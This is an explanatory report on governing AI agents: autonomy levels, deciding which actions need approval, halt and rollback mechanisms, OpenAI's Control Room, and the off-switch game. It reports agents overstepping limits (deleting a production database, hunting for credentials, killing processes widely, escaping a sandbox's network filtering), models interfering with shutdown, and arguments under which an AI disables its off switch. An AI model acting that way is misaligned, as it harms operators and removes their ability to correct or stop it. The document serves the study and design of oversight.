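They describe two systems in use, each with a permission one level below its capability. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Reviewers rated its capability C4 but set its permission at A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt downstream data. Each agent within the system rated only C3, but together the agents could find a gap, diagnose its cause and start a repair, so the system as a whole was rated C4. Reviewing each agent separately would have missed this higher combined capability.

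The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It was rated C3 but may only advise (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

These cases show that a company can apply the scheme, but they are not evidence that it prevents accidents. The order of the levels is also a little odd, since an A1 agent can carry out a task while an A2 agent can only recommend one. A rating has no effect on an agent unless something enforces it.

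### A grid of autonomy and agency

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) combines the five user roles with five levels of agency. At level 1, a model can only work with the text it receives. At level 2, it can use safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields. At level 3, it can read outside sources but not change them. At level 4, it can also make changes that are easy to undo, such as creating draft records, and at level 5, it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

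The grid shows two fairly safe ways to get useful work from an agent. A company can give an agent powerful tools and have a person trigger every step, or it can let an agent run almost unsupervised with read-only access, for example to scan new legislation and write briefings. Safin and Balta say that an agent with both powerful tools and high autonomy would offer the most value but is currently the hardest to deploy.

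They sketch curves through the grid to suggest which combinations are equally workable, but they don't derive the curves from a formula. An agent can cause harm even when it is only reading. It could leak customer data through the text of a web search, or slow down a database with too many queries.

Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, so a manager's approval doesn't make a deletion easier to undo. They point out that adding a checkpoint, a fixed pause for human review, lowers the agent's autonomy only at that step. The invented agent could wait for approval before deleting a database and do the rest of its maintenance alone. Its 10,000 daily actions would then fall in several cells of the grid, with the 200 irreversible ones at the highest level of agency.

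Safin and Balta's version of the observer role lets the observer intervene, while the original by Feng and colleagues provides only the off-switch.

### Levels for a trading agent

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes autonomy levels that can change while an agent is running. At A0 the agent only observes. At A1 it can analyse and make proposals, and at A2 it can act after a person approves. At A3 it acts alone within set limits, and at A4 it can also delegate to other agents. Shajari wrote these levels for automated trading and does not present them as universal.

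Besides an autonomy level, each permission in Shajari's scheme specifies the actions, accounts and markets it covers, along with financial limits, approval requirements and an expiry date. In one test with a simulated broker, the market moved into conditions that earlier evaluations of the agent had not covered. Although the agent had not changed, the software reduced its autonomy from A3 to A1, cut its maximum order from $10,000 to $1,000 and withdrew its permission to trade live. The software restored the permissions when the market returned to normal.

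Another test applied two policies to the same evidence. After the market changed, a cautious policy again put the agent at A1 with a $1,000 limit. A policy that allowed more risk left the agent at A3, trading live with a $5,000 limit. The right level therefore depends on how much risk an organisation will accept as well as on the evidence about the agent.

### The case against levels

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. The board's task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of these levels and concluded that they were "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process".

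A system can be at several levels of autonomy at once. A drone might follow its route alone while a person interprets its video, and the division of work may change when the drone lands. A single level for the whole mission hides these differences.

The Board also thought that levels focus attention on the computer rather than on how well the person and computer work together. Military planners had turned the levels into road maps, with each new level as a milestone. In the Board's view, this produced brittle systems that needed extra staff to fill gaps in what they could do and adapted poorly to new missions. It also objected to the idea of a fully autonomous system, since people supervise every system to some degree.

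The Board wanted designers to decide explicitly which tasks belong to the person and which to the computer, for each phase of a mission and each rank from vehicle operator to mission commander. Designers would also have to state the trade-offs, for example between a plan that is ideal for expected conditions and one that copes better with surprises.

Shajari states the objection more formally. Permission A is no broader than permission B only if B allows every request that A allows. Many pairs of permissions fail this test in both directions. Suppose one permission lets the invented agent delete files of up to 1 gigabyte at any hour, and another lets it delete files of up to 100 gigabytes, but only at night. Each allows deletions that the other forbids, so no single number can rank them correctly.

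The main reply is that levels still work as labels if people assign them to each kind of action. The Board's own account supports this. According to the Board, Sheridan intended his levels as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine are interacting at a given moment, and the planners misread them. SAE's standard is also narrower than people often assume, since it classifies each driving feature separately, and one car can have features at different levels. Having few labels also helps in practice. Zheng and colleagues kept theirs to five partly because lawyers and risk managers, as well as engineers, have to use them.

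This reply addresses the problem of using a single number, but it depends on sorting actions into sensible classes. Actions that look harmless individually can also cause harm together. Deleting one backup is reversible while another copy exists, but an agent could delete every copy in turn. A label such as "approver" also doesn't show whether the approver has enough time or information to make a good decision, which was a large part of the Board's concern.

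### What a specification needs

A company can deal with some of these problems by writing down the details behind each label. A usable specification has a row for each class of action and at least six fields:

- **Action class:** the kind of action that the permission covers.
- **Operating domain:** the limits within which it applies.
- **Who approves:** a named role, or nobody.
- **Time allowed to intervene:** how long people have to prevent serious harm.
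- **Fallback:** who or what takes over if the agent fails or leaves its operating domain.
- **Expiry:** when the permission ends unless someone renews it.

An agent that spends money or directs other agents would also need Shajari's fields for financial limits and delegation. Two rows for the invented server agent might look like this, with invented details:

| Action class | Operating domain | Who approves | Time allowed to intervene | Fallback | Expiry |
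|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a web server | The company's 40 web servers, one at a time, while a standby server is running | Nobody | 5 minutes | The standby server takes over automatically, then the on-call engineer repairs the fault | After 90 days, or when the model or its tools change |
| Delete a database | Databases on the company's retirement list, during office hours | The database's owner | 24 hours between approval and deletion | The database stays in place and the on-call engineer takes over | Each approval after one week; the permission after 30 days, or when the model or its tools change |

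For restarts, suppose customers would notice a failed server after 5 minutes and the on-call engineer takes 15 minutes to respond at night. The engineer would respond too late to be the fallback, so the company needs the automatic standby.

Even one class of action, deletions, doesn't fit a single level of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If the owner never replies to the request, the database stays, as at level 5. Once the owner approves, the agent deletes the database after 24 hours unless an engineer cancels, which is closer to level 6. The delay uses only a little storage.

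## Deciding which actions need a person

The sample specification lets the hypothetical server agent restart a web server without approval but requires the owner's approval before it deletes a database. To fill in the remaining rows, the company has to list every action the agent's tools allow, work out how each could cause harm, sort the actions by that harm, and decide which need a person.

### Listing what the tools allow

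The list should cover everything the agent could do with its tools, passwords and access keys, including things the company would never ask for. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS. An agent working in the staging environment, where engineers try out changes, reportedly deleted the live customer database and its backups. A list of what the agent could reach would have included both.

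Some tools let an agent do almost anything. An agent with permission to run Python programs, for example, can do whatever a Python program can do on that machine. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users of the company's coding agent had written rules that let some commands run without an approval prompt, and many of these rules were as broad as permission to run any Python program.

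Agents also find access that nobody meant to give them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that searched configuration files for other access tokens after a login error. The list should therefore include any credentials stored where the agent can read them.

### Finding the hazards

A list of commands doesn't show when each one is dangerous. Engineers work this out for aircraft and other complex systems using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain that analysts first name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then map who or what gives commands, what receives them, and what information comes back. The source of a command may be a person, a program or, as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes, an AI agent. Next, the analysts look for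 commands that would be unsafe in some situation, and finally they ask what could cause someone or something to give them.

STPA suits agents because it doesn't assume that an accident starts with a broken part. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Every part worked as its designers intended, but the devices disabled cars that were travelling by ferry, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks arrived.

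A command can be unsafe in four ways. Applied to the invented agent's database deletions, they might look like this:

| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The agent fails to delete former customers' records by the legal deadline. |
| Wrongly given | The agent deletes a database that the billing program still uses. |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The agent deletes the old database before it has finished copying the records to the new one. |
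| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent stops a gradual purge halfway, leaving orders without customers, or lets it run on into current records. |

Wrong duration applies only to actions that last over time, such as a purge that continues until the agent stops it, and not to a single delete command.

Deleting a retired database is routine, so each entry has to state the situation that makes the command unsafe, such as "while the billing program still uses it". Leveson and Thomas warn against describing the agent's mistaken belief instead. An out-of-date label that makes the database look retired is a possible cause of the unsafe command, not the situation that makes it unsafe.

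An approval requirement doesn't help when an agent fails to delete something it should have, because the agent never requests approval. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a "mustlist" of required steps. For example, a calendar agent must email every attendee whenever it changes a meeting.

STPA is a worst-case method, so analysts record an unsafe command even if a safeguard already exists or the harm seems unlikely. This can produce a long list that doesn't show which commands matter most.

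### Sorting the actions

Four properties help rank the list: how severe the loss would be, whether people can undo it, how far it would spread, and how quickly it would become serious.

Reversibility depends on the setting. Zheng and colleagues count a change to stored source code as reversible, but not a command to an industrial chemical process. A company can sometimes make an action reversible. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compares permanently deleting a file with moving it to a trash folder that keeps it for 30 days. Moving the file does nearly the same job and needs much less supervision.

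How far an action's effects spread depends on what it changes. A change to a shared setting, for example, can affect every system that uses it. Ji and colleagues gave coding agents 69 kinds of software maintenance task, often with deliberately vague instructions. On tasks that changed one contained object, such as a code branch, the agents exceeded the intended scope in 14% to 38% of runs. The rate was 60% for tasks involving deployment and traffic, and 77% for infrastructure settings, although the last figure comes from few tasks.

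The company can then assign each class of action to one of four treatments:

| Treatment | Suitable actions | Example for the invented agent |
|---|---|---|
| Free action | Small, contained losses that are easy to undo | Reading logs |
| Action with notice | Moderate losses that develop slowly enough for a person to step in | Moving old files to a 30-day trash folder |
| Approval | Losses that are severe, irreversible, widespread or fast | Deleting a retired database |
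| Prohibition | Actions that the agent never needs, or that no single approver should be able to allow | Deleting the last backup of a live database |

A single risky property may be enough for an action to require a person's approval. For example, engineers can reverse a change to a website's traffic routing in seconds, but a mistake would reach every customer before anyone read the notice of the change.

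### When asking is worth its cost

When it isn't obvious whether an action needs a person's approval, the company can compare the cost of asking a reviewer with the loss that asking would prevent. Let *p* be the chance that the action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches the harm, and *c* the cost of asking, including the reviewer's time and the delay.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, harmful actions get through only when the reviewer misses them, so the expected loss falls to *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*), but the company also pays *c*. Asking is cheaper when

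*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

Suppose *p* is 0.001, *d* is 0.5 and *c* is $5. For a $100,000 loss, asking saves an expected $50, so the agent should ask. For a $50 loss, asking saves an expected 2.5 cents, so the agent should go ahead without asking. The break-even loss is $10,000.

For the $100,000 loss, asking is worth the cost if the reviewer catches more than 5% of harmful actions. People caught 13.6% in an Anthropic experiment, and even at that rate asking would save $13.60. The remaining risk may still be unacceptable when asking is worth the cost, because a reviewer who catches half the harmful actions lets the other half through.

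*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simpler rule, under which the agent asks a person when its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the action costs more than a set budget. The company would then spend $5 on a question even about permanently deleting a $50 file. But it wouldn't have to estimate *L* or *d*, and a program can easily enforce the rule. The hypothetical agent takes only 200 irreversible actions a day, so asking about all of them would cost $1,000 a day, which the company could afford.

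An agent can sometimes search for an answer before asking a person. In a mathematical model in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the best policy is to ask at once when the penalty for asking is small, after three failed searches when the penalty is 8 units, and after six when it is 60. The invented agent could improve its estimate of *p* by checking whether any program had recently used a database, but no amount of searching can give it permission.

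### Where the rule fails

The rule is unreliable for catastrophes because it depends on tiny probabilities that nobody can check. Suppose a deletion could cost the company $100 million, and its engineers estimate the chance at one in a billion. Asking a person would then save 5 cents on average. If the true chance is one in a million, it would save $50, and the company is unlikely to have enough data to tell which figure is right. An average also doesn't distinguish many small losses from one that bankrupts the company.

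One remedy, described in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), is to let an agent proceed only if both the expected loss and the probability of a loss above a set size are low. If nobody can estimate that probability, the company can require approval for every action of that type.

Some losses have no agreed price. If the agent exposes medical records, much of the harm falls on the patients, and a company that counts only its own costs will set *L* too low. In such cases, prohibiting the action or requiring a person to approve it is easier to defend than inventing a price.

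The rule can also fail when many copies of an agent make the same mistake. Suppose there is a 0.001 chance that the agent has misread a rule about old log files, and that wrongly deleting one file costs $100. Asking about one file would save 5 cents. If 1,000 copies each delete a file because of the same misreading, the loss is $100,000, and asking once about the rule would save $50. The company should therefore calculate *L* for the whole batch, which can be large. Anthropic reports that Claude once tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of programs running inside Anthropic before a safeguard stopped it.

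Errors can also feed into later actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a simple cost model of this. If errors don't spread, the cheapest policy is to review everything when the expected harm exceeds the cost of review, and nothing otherwise. If they do spread, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even when the harm from each is less than the cost of review. In one case, where the harm per action was about a third of the cost of review, the best policy was to review about a fifth of actions. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from real agents.

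Finally, steps that are harmless on their own can together cause harm. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent that moves a work meeting because the meeting clashes with the user's appointment for a sexually transmitted disease. Reading the calendar, moving the meeting and emailing a colleague are all routine, but the agent's email mentions the appointment, so a separate calculation for each step would not reveal the problem.

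Doshi and colleagues propose labelling private data and having software outside the agent block any sequence of actions that would send it to the wrong person. In a formal model of such a system, an automated checker quickly found leaks without the blocking rules and none with them, though it only checked sequences up to a limited length. They deliberately chose a narrow agent rather than a general-purpose one.

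### What current products and guides do

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used "auto mode" by default for new sessions on several plans since August 2026. It sorts actions roughly as follows:

| Action | Treatment in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching files | Free |
| Editing files within the project | Free, because people can review the changes through version control |
| Running commands, fetching web pages or changing files elsewhere | A classifier, which is a separate AI model, allows or blocks the action |
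| Sending code or secrets to an outside destination | Blocked; the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally |

After a block, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. Manual approval resumes after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The classifier treats a chain of commands as one action, which helps it catch harmful sequences if the agent submits them together.

In an early evaluation, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded what the user had authorised. In most of the cases it missed, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. In a later test, the classifier caught 89% of staged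 dangerous commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and these would include the invented agent's database deletions.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends checking prohibitions first, then automatic permissions, and sending everything else to a person. An unanticipated action therefore goes to a person, whereas in Claude Code's auto mode it goes to the classifier. *Magentic-UI* (2025) also has a model decide. The model is instructed to require approval for submitting forms, sending emails and making purchases, and whenever it is unsure, but not for ordinary searches.

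Security agencies make similar distinctions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published by Australia's cyber agency, ASD, and partner agencies, recommends that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Agents built on the same model may share its mistakes, so their agreement could be weak evidence that an action is sound. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the guide's examples of actions that need a person: "system resets, network egress or deletion of critical records". (Network egress means sending data out of the network.) A company still has to decide which of its records are critical. Singapore's IMDA, which regulates the country's digital industries, asks for human approval at high-stakes or irreversible steps and for regular audits of whether that oversight works.

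*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) provides a table for recording such decisions. The table resembles the sample specification but adds columns for the person accountable for the agent's actions and the risk that remains. An agent that removes phishing emails might read every mailbox freely but need approval to delete a message permanently. Many organisations have no such record. In a 2026 survey that Zeltser cites, 39% of respondents said they used generative AI for security work informally, without a policy.

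### Whether the agent can judge when to ask

Besides fixed checkpoints, Safin and Balta describe escalation, where the agent decides for itself to stop and ask. Escalation can catch problems that nobody foresaw, but it relies on the agent's judgment.

Pochampally tested that judgment in ten models. When the models were asked about a proposed action, making it irreversible lowered the share of trials in which they chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points. But when they had to carry out 48 of the same scenarios with simulated tools, every model asked for permission less often than it had when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause of the drop is unclear because the second test also left out the proposed action and any mention of permission.

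Ji and colleagues found a similar weakness in agents running with approval prompts switched off. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0% when it would have spread and been irreversible. In 56% to 68% of the runs where they acted, depending on the model and software, they went beyond what the user intended. The agents asked more often when the instruction didn't make clear which object to change. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing name gives the agent an obvious question to ask, while danger alone does not. Both studies used models weaker than the best available in December 2026, so newer agents may do better.

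Clear rules help a great deal. When Pochampally gave three of the models written policies that settled whether to ask, their accuracy was 97.3% to 100%, and all six errors were unnecessary questions. This fits the security agencies' advice, reported by CyberScoop, that system designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agent can still ask more often than the rules require. The invented company could require approval for every database deletion, enforce this with software outside the agent, and let the agent ask about any other action it is unsure of.

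## Ways to stop, pause, take over and undo

Even if the company requires approval for all 200 irreversible actions, the invented server agent still takes 9,800 other actions a day without asking. An engineer who sees one of these going wrong needs a way to override the agent, and choosing the wrong one can do more damage than the agent's original mistake. The engineer can halt the agent, pause it, take over its work, withdraw its credentials (passwords and access keys) or undo what it has done.

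### Stop categories for machines

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- **Category 0:** the controls cut power to the motors at once, and the machine comes to rest however it can.
- **Category 1:** the controls bring the machine to a stop under power, then cut the power.
- **Category 2:** the controls bring the machine to a stop and leave the power on.

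An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. A machine stopped in category 2 still has power, so a fault could set it moving again. But cutting the power at once can be slower or more dangerous than braking first. A heavy saw blade can spin for minutes after losing power, while its motor could brake it in seconds. A robot arm that loses power may drop whatever it is holding. Designers therefore choose the category after assessing the machine's risks.

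The first three overrides below are rough software equivalents of these categories.

| Override | What happens | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate halt (like category 0) | The operator cuts the agent off in the middle of whatever it is doing | The agent is causing serious harm or evading control | Work stays half-finished |
| Orderly halt (like category 1) | The agent or another program finishes or reverses the current step, and then the agent stops | Stopping midway would cause more harm than a short delay | The agent has more time to do damage |
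| Pause (like category 2) | The agent stops acting but keeps its memory and access | Something looks odd and a person needs time to check | The agent resumes too early or with outdated information |
| Manual takeover | An engineer finishes the job by hand | The work can't safely stop | The engineer doesn't know what the agent has already done |
| Withdrawal of credentials | Engineers cancel the agent's passwords and keys | The people at risk can't stop the agent itself | The agent keeps running and may have other keys |
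| Rollback | Engineers restore an earlier version of the data or settings | The harm is done but is reversible | Good changes made since then disappear |

An operator can combine an orderly halt with a forced one by setting a deadline. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on groups of servers, sends a program a shutdown signal and, by default, kills it if it is still running 30 seconds later. If the operator doubts the agent's judgment, a separate, simpler program should do the cleanup.

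A pause causes little disruption, so it is a sensible response to a weak warning. It can also apply to a whole class of work, as in the August 2026 pause that OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes. After a pause, the agent should repeat its checks, because a database that nobody was using before the pause may now be in use.

### Takeover, credentials and rollback

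Manual takeover depends on a good handover. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, treats a transfer of control as a process that takes resources and involves uncertainty. It also covers whether people can observe the system's state and change it. To take over from the server agent, an engineer needs an up-to-date record of finished and unfinished steps, and the agent has to stop changing the same data. Otherwise the engineer might restore a table while the agent deletes it again. The specification is a general framework, so the company still has to decide which states matter and how long a transfer may take.

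Withdrawing credentials works even for people who have no control over the agent, such as Hugging Face's staff in July 2026. However, many databases check a password only when a program connects, so a connected agent can carry on until someone closes the connection. Some access tokens also remain valid until they expire, and the agent may have found other credentials. Withdrawing all credentials at once may prevent the agent from completing a step that would have made the system safe.

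Rollback requires backups that the agent can't delete, and it should normally come after a halt, or the agent may repeat its mistake. If engineers restore last night's backup at noon, they lose the morning's orders unless they have a separate record. Rollback also can't recall a sent email or make someone forget leaked data.

### How a halt can do harm

Databases group small sets of changes into transactions, in which either every change takes effect or none does. If a halt interrupts a transaction, the database discards the unfinished transaction. A job that moves data between two machines usually involves many transactions, so a halt can leave the job half-finished even when each transaction works correctly. A halted agent may also leave a table locked, which blocks every other program that needs it.

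Another problem is orphaned sub-agents. An agent may start other agents or background programs to do parts of a job, and on most servers these don't stop when the program that started them does. They may carry on with nobody reading their results, or keep retrying a step that can no longer succeed. Developers can register every sub-agent under the same job number, so that a single command stops them all. They can also make each sub-agent stop itself if its permission to run isn't renewed within, say, a minute.

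Software has no single safe state, so developers have to define one for each kind of job. At a minimum, the data should be complete, essential services should be running, and no locks or sub-agents should remain. Suppose the invented agent is moving a customer database to a new machine:

| Last step completed | Can engineers leave it there? | Way to a safe state |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the records to the new machine | Yes, because the old database still works | None needed |
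| 2. Stop the old database accepting changes | No, because customers can't place orders | Let the old database accept changes again |
| 3. Copy the latest changes across | No, for the same reason | Reverse step 2 or go on to step 4 |
| 4. Switch the company's software to the new database | Yes, because the new database works and the old one still exists | None needed |
| 5. Delete the old database | Only if the new copy is complete | None without a backup |

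An immediate halt after step 2 would stop the company from taking orders until someone noticed. An orderly halt would reverse that step first. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this approach in *Sagas* (1987), a paper on long database jobs. Developers split the job into short steps and write a compensating step to undo each one. This works for steps 1 to 4, but no compensating step can recreate a deleted database from nothing.

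IEEE 7009, a 2024 standard on fail-safe design for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, covers failures in general, including those where nobody has pressed a stop button. It provides procedures for measuring and certifying a system's ability to fail safely, on a scale from weak to strong. A scale is more useful than a yes-or-no label because an agent might fail safely while copying files but badly while switching databases.

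### Where an override can sit

Developers can train a model to stop when someone asks. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, follows this approach. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It would require Microsoft's models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The company had not used the draft in training, so nobody can yet say how well models would follow it. Microsoft planned a revision to guide development from 2027.

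*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites tests in which some frontier models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. A model could do this without any wish to survive, because shutdown would leave the task unfinished. The researcher Paul Christiano has argued, however, that rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance could make a model reliably accept correction. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls this argument the strongest reply to its concerns about AI systems resisting human vetoes. The success of such training depends largely on whether the behaviour carries over to situations unlike those in training.

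The software around the model can also stop it. An agent's commands usually pass through a program that runs its tools, and that program can check for a stop order before each command. Because it tracks which step is under way, it is well suited to halting the agent in an orderly way. But an agent with administrator access to the same machine might change the program, and commands already running elsewhere may continue.

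An infrastructure override acts on the computers, networks and accounts the agent needs. The host can refuse to run the model, disconnect a machine or cancel credentials, whether or not the agent cooperates. These measures are blunt, and they work only if the operator knows where every copy is running, which OpenAI did not know in July 2026.

The layers complement each other. Training might help an agent leave its work in order when it stops, the surrounding software can manage the halt, and the infrastructure can end the run if both fail. A halt that doesn't depend on the model is particularly important because the fault may be that the model is unwilling to stop.

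None of this works fully once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training, and the release itself is irreversible. Anyone who downloads the file can copy it and run it without contacting the developer. The developer can remove the file from its own website, and hosting companies can stop the copies on their machines, but nobody has a list of all the other copies or a connection to them. If the model was trained to stop when told, its copies will keep that behavior, but a new owner can train it away.

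### OpenAI's Control Room

The 35-second halt that OpenAI reported in November 2026 relies on an infrastructure system that, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, tracks every research job that runs a model and can stop or pause any of them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published nine days later, describes the company's wider safeguards, including sandboxes and monitoring.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how OpenAI's Control Room system works. Separate monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a possible problem, they alert staff or pause the job directly, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission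 and refuses if it doesn't. The halt can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because temporarily stored permissions can be slightly out of date. OpenAI is trying to make it immediate.

If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns. An agent therefore can't escape a halt by disabling the system. But one fault could stop all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs at once, which may be acceptable in research but could be dangerous in a hospital. Control Room doesn't cover OpenAI's services for customers, but the company says it already has other ways to withdraw the models they use.

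Control Room stops a model from producing new output, but not necessarily everything the model has already started. If an agent has started a program that deletes old files, the program may keep deleting them after the model stops producing output. A company that copied the design would also need a way to stop commands and sub-agents that are still running.

### How much an agent does before it stops

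Suppose an engineer takes 5 minutes to notice that the invented agent has gone wrong and 1 minute to decide what to do, and the halt takes 35 seconds. That makes 395 seconds. At 10,000 actions a day, the agent acts about once every 8.6 seconds, so it takes about 46 more actions before it stops. At 200 irreversible actions a day, about one of the 46 would be irreversible, unless an approval requirement or interlock blocked it. (The average is 0.91. If irreversible actions come at random times, the chance of at least one is about 60%.)

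| Stage | Time | Further actions | Irreversible actions, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 5 minutes | 34.7 | 0.69 |
| Decide | 1 minute | 6.9 | 0.14 |
| Halt | 35 seconds | 4.1 | 0.08 |
| Total | 6 minutes 35 seconds | 45.7 | 0.91 |

An instant halt would prevent only about four of the 46 actions. Halving the time it takes to notice the problem would prevent about 17, so the company should probably improve its monitoring first.

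Assuming a steady pace is optimistic, because a faulty agent could issue a burst of deletions within seconds. The company could use software to limit the agent to one irreversible action every seven minutes. This would still allow about 205 a day, enough for the agent's normal work, but at most one could begin during the response time.

Real responses can be much slower. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident on 20 September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room. An agent in a training sandbox found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it 3 minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.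 In that time, the invented agent would take about 1,100 actions, including 22 or 23 irreversible ones. A fast halt does little good if nobody gives the order or the automatic trigger fails, so operators also have to test the whole sequence.

### The off-switch game

An AI system pursuing almost any goal has some reason to avoid shutdown, even if nobody has programmed it to protect itself. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell has put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

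*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of a robot and a person. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is. When considering an action, the robot can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

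For example, suppose the robot thinks the action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the person always judges correctly, the robot gets the +10 when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, so waiting is worth 6. Now suppose that the person makes the wrong choice at rate *e*, blocking good actions and allowing bad ones equally often. Waiting is then worth

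0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

Waiting is worth more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. At an error rate of 0.1, it is worth 5, so the robot should defer. At 0.5, it is worth 1, so the robot does better by ignoring the person.

When an action's possible gain and loss are the same size, a robot that expects the action to be good should defer to a person only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. If the robot is 99% sure the action is good, the person's error rate must be below 1%. An overconfident robot therefore has little reason to keep its off switch.

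This changes when the possible loss is large. Suppose the robot has a 99% chance of gaining 10 and a 1% chance of losing 500. Acting is worth 4.9 on average, and waiting for the person to decide is better if the person errs less than about a third of the time. A robot that accounts for rare disasters will therefore defer even to a person who often makes mistakes.

The argument works only if the person's decision carries information about whether the action is good. If the switch went off at random, the robot would gain nothing by waiting for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to give an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car.

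The single error rate is a simplification, similar to one in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025). In the original model, the person makes more mistakes when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to other patterns of human error.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with too much uncertainty does less useful work, so designers have reason not to make AI systems as unsure as possible. The loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from, which is a problem for general-purpose agents because they have a great many.

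### Replies to the off-switch game

One objection is that the game ignores losses caused by delay. If the person errs 20% of the time, waiting in the first example is worth 4, so acting at once is better if the delay reduces that value by more than 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves raise another problem, which is that a robot that can learn what the person wants in some other way may prefer to disable the switch, find out, and then decide. An agent that can read a company's email and records has many other ways to learn this.

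The programmers may also make mistakes. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed cases in which errors in the programmed description of what people might want removed the system's incentive to obey. If the system doesn't consider the correct goal as a possibility, it can become confident in a wrong one and have no reason to follow instructions.

Even a perfectly rational person may not be enough. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an AI assistant has some code for deleting a person's files. Only the person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

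| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The average result, counting refusals as 0, is 1. Under the best policy, the assistant runs the version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the version 2.0 code, which raises the average to 1.75. An assistant that serves the person well will therefore sometimes act without asking them.

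One remedy is for the assistant to report what it knows. Garber and colleagues show that an assistant that can communicate everything it has observed can always leave the decision to the person without any loss. But limited communication can make the assistant defer less often, and so can giving the person more information. A slightly better approval screen therefore may not make the assistant defer more often.

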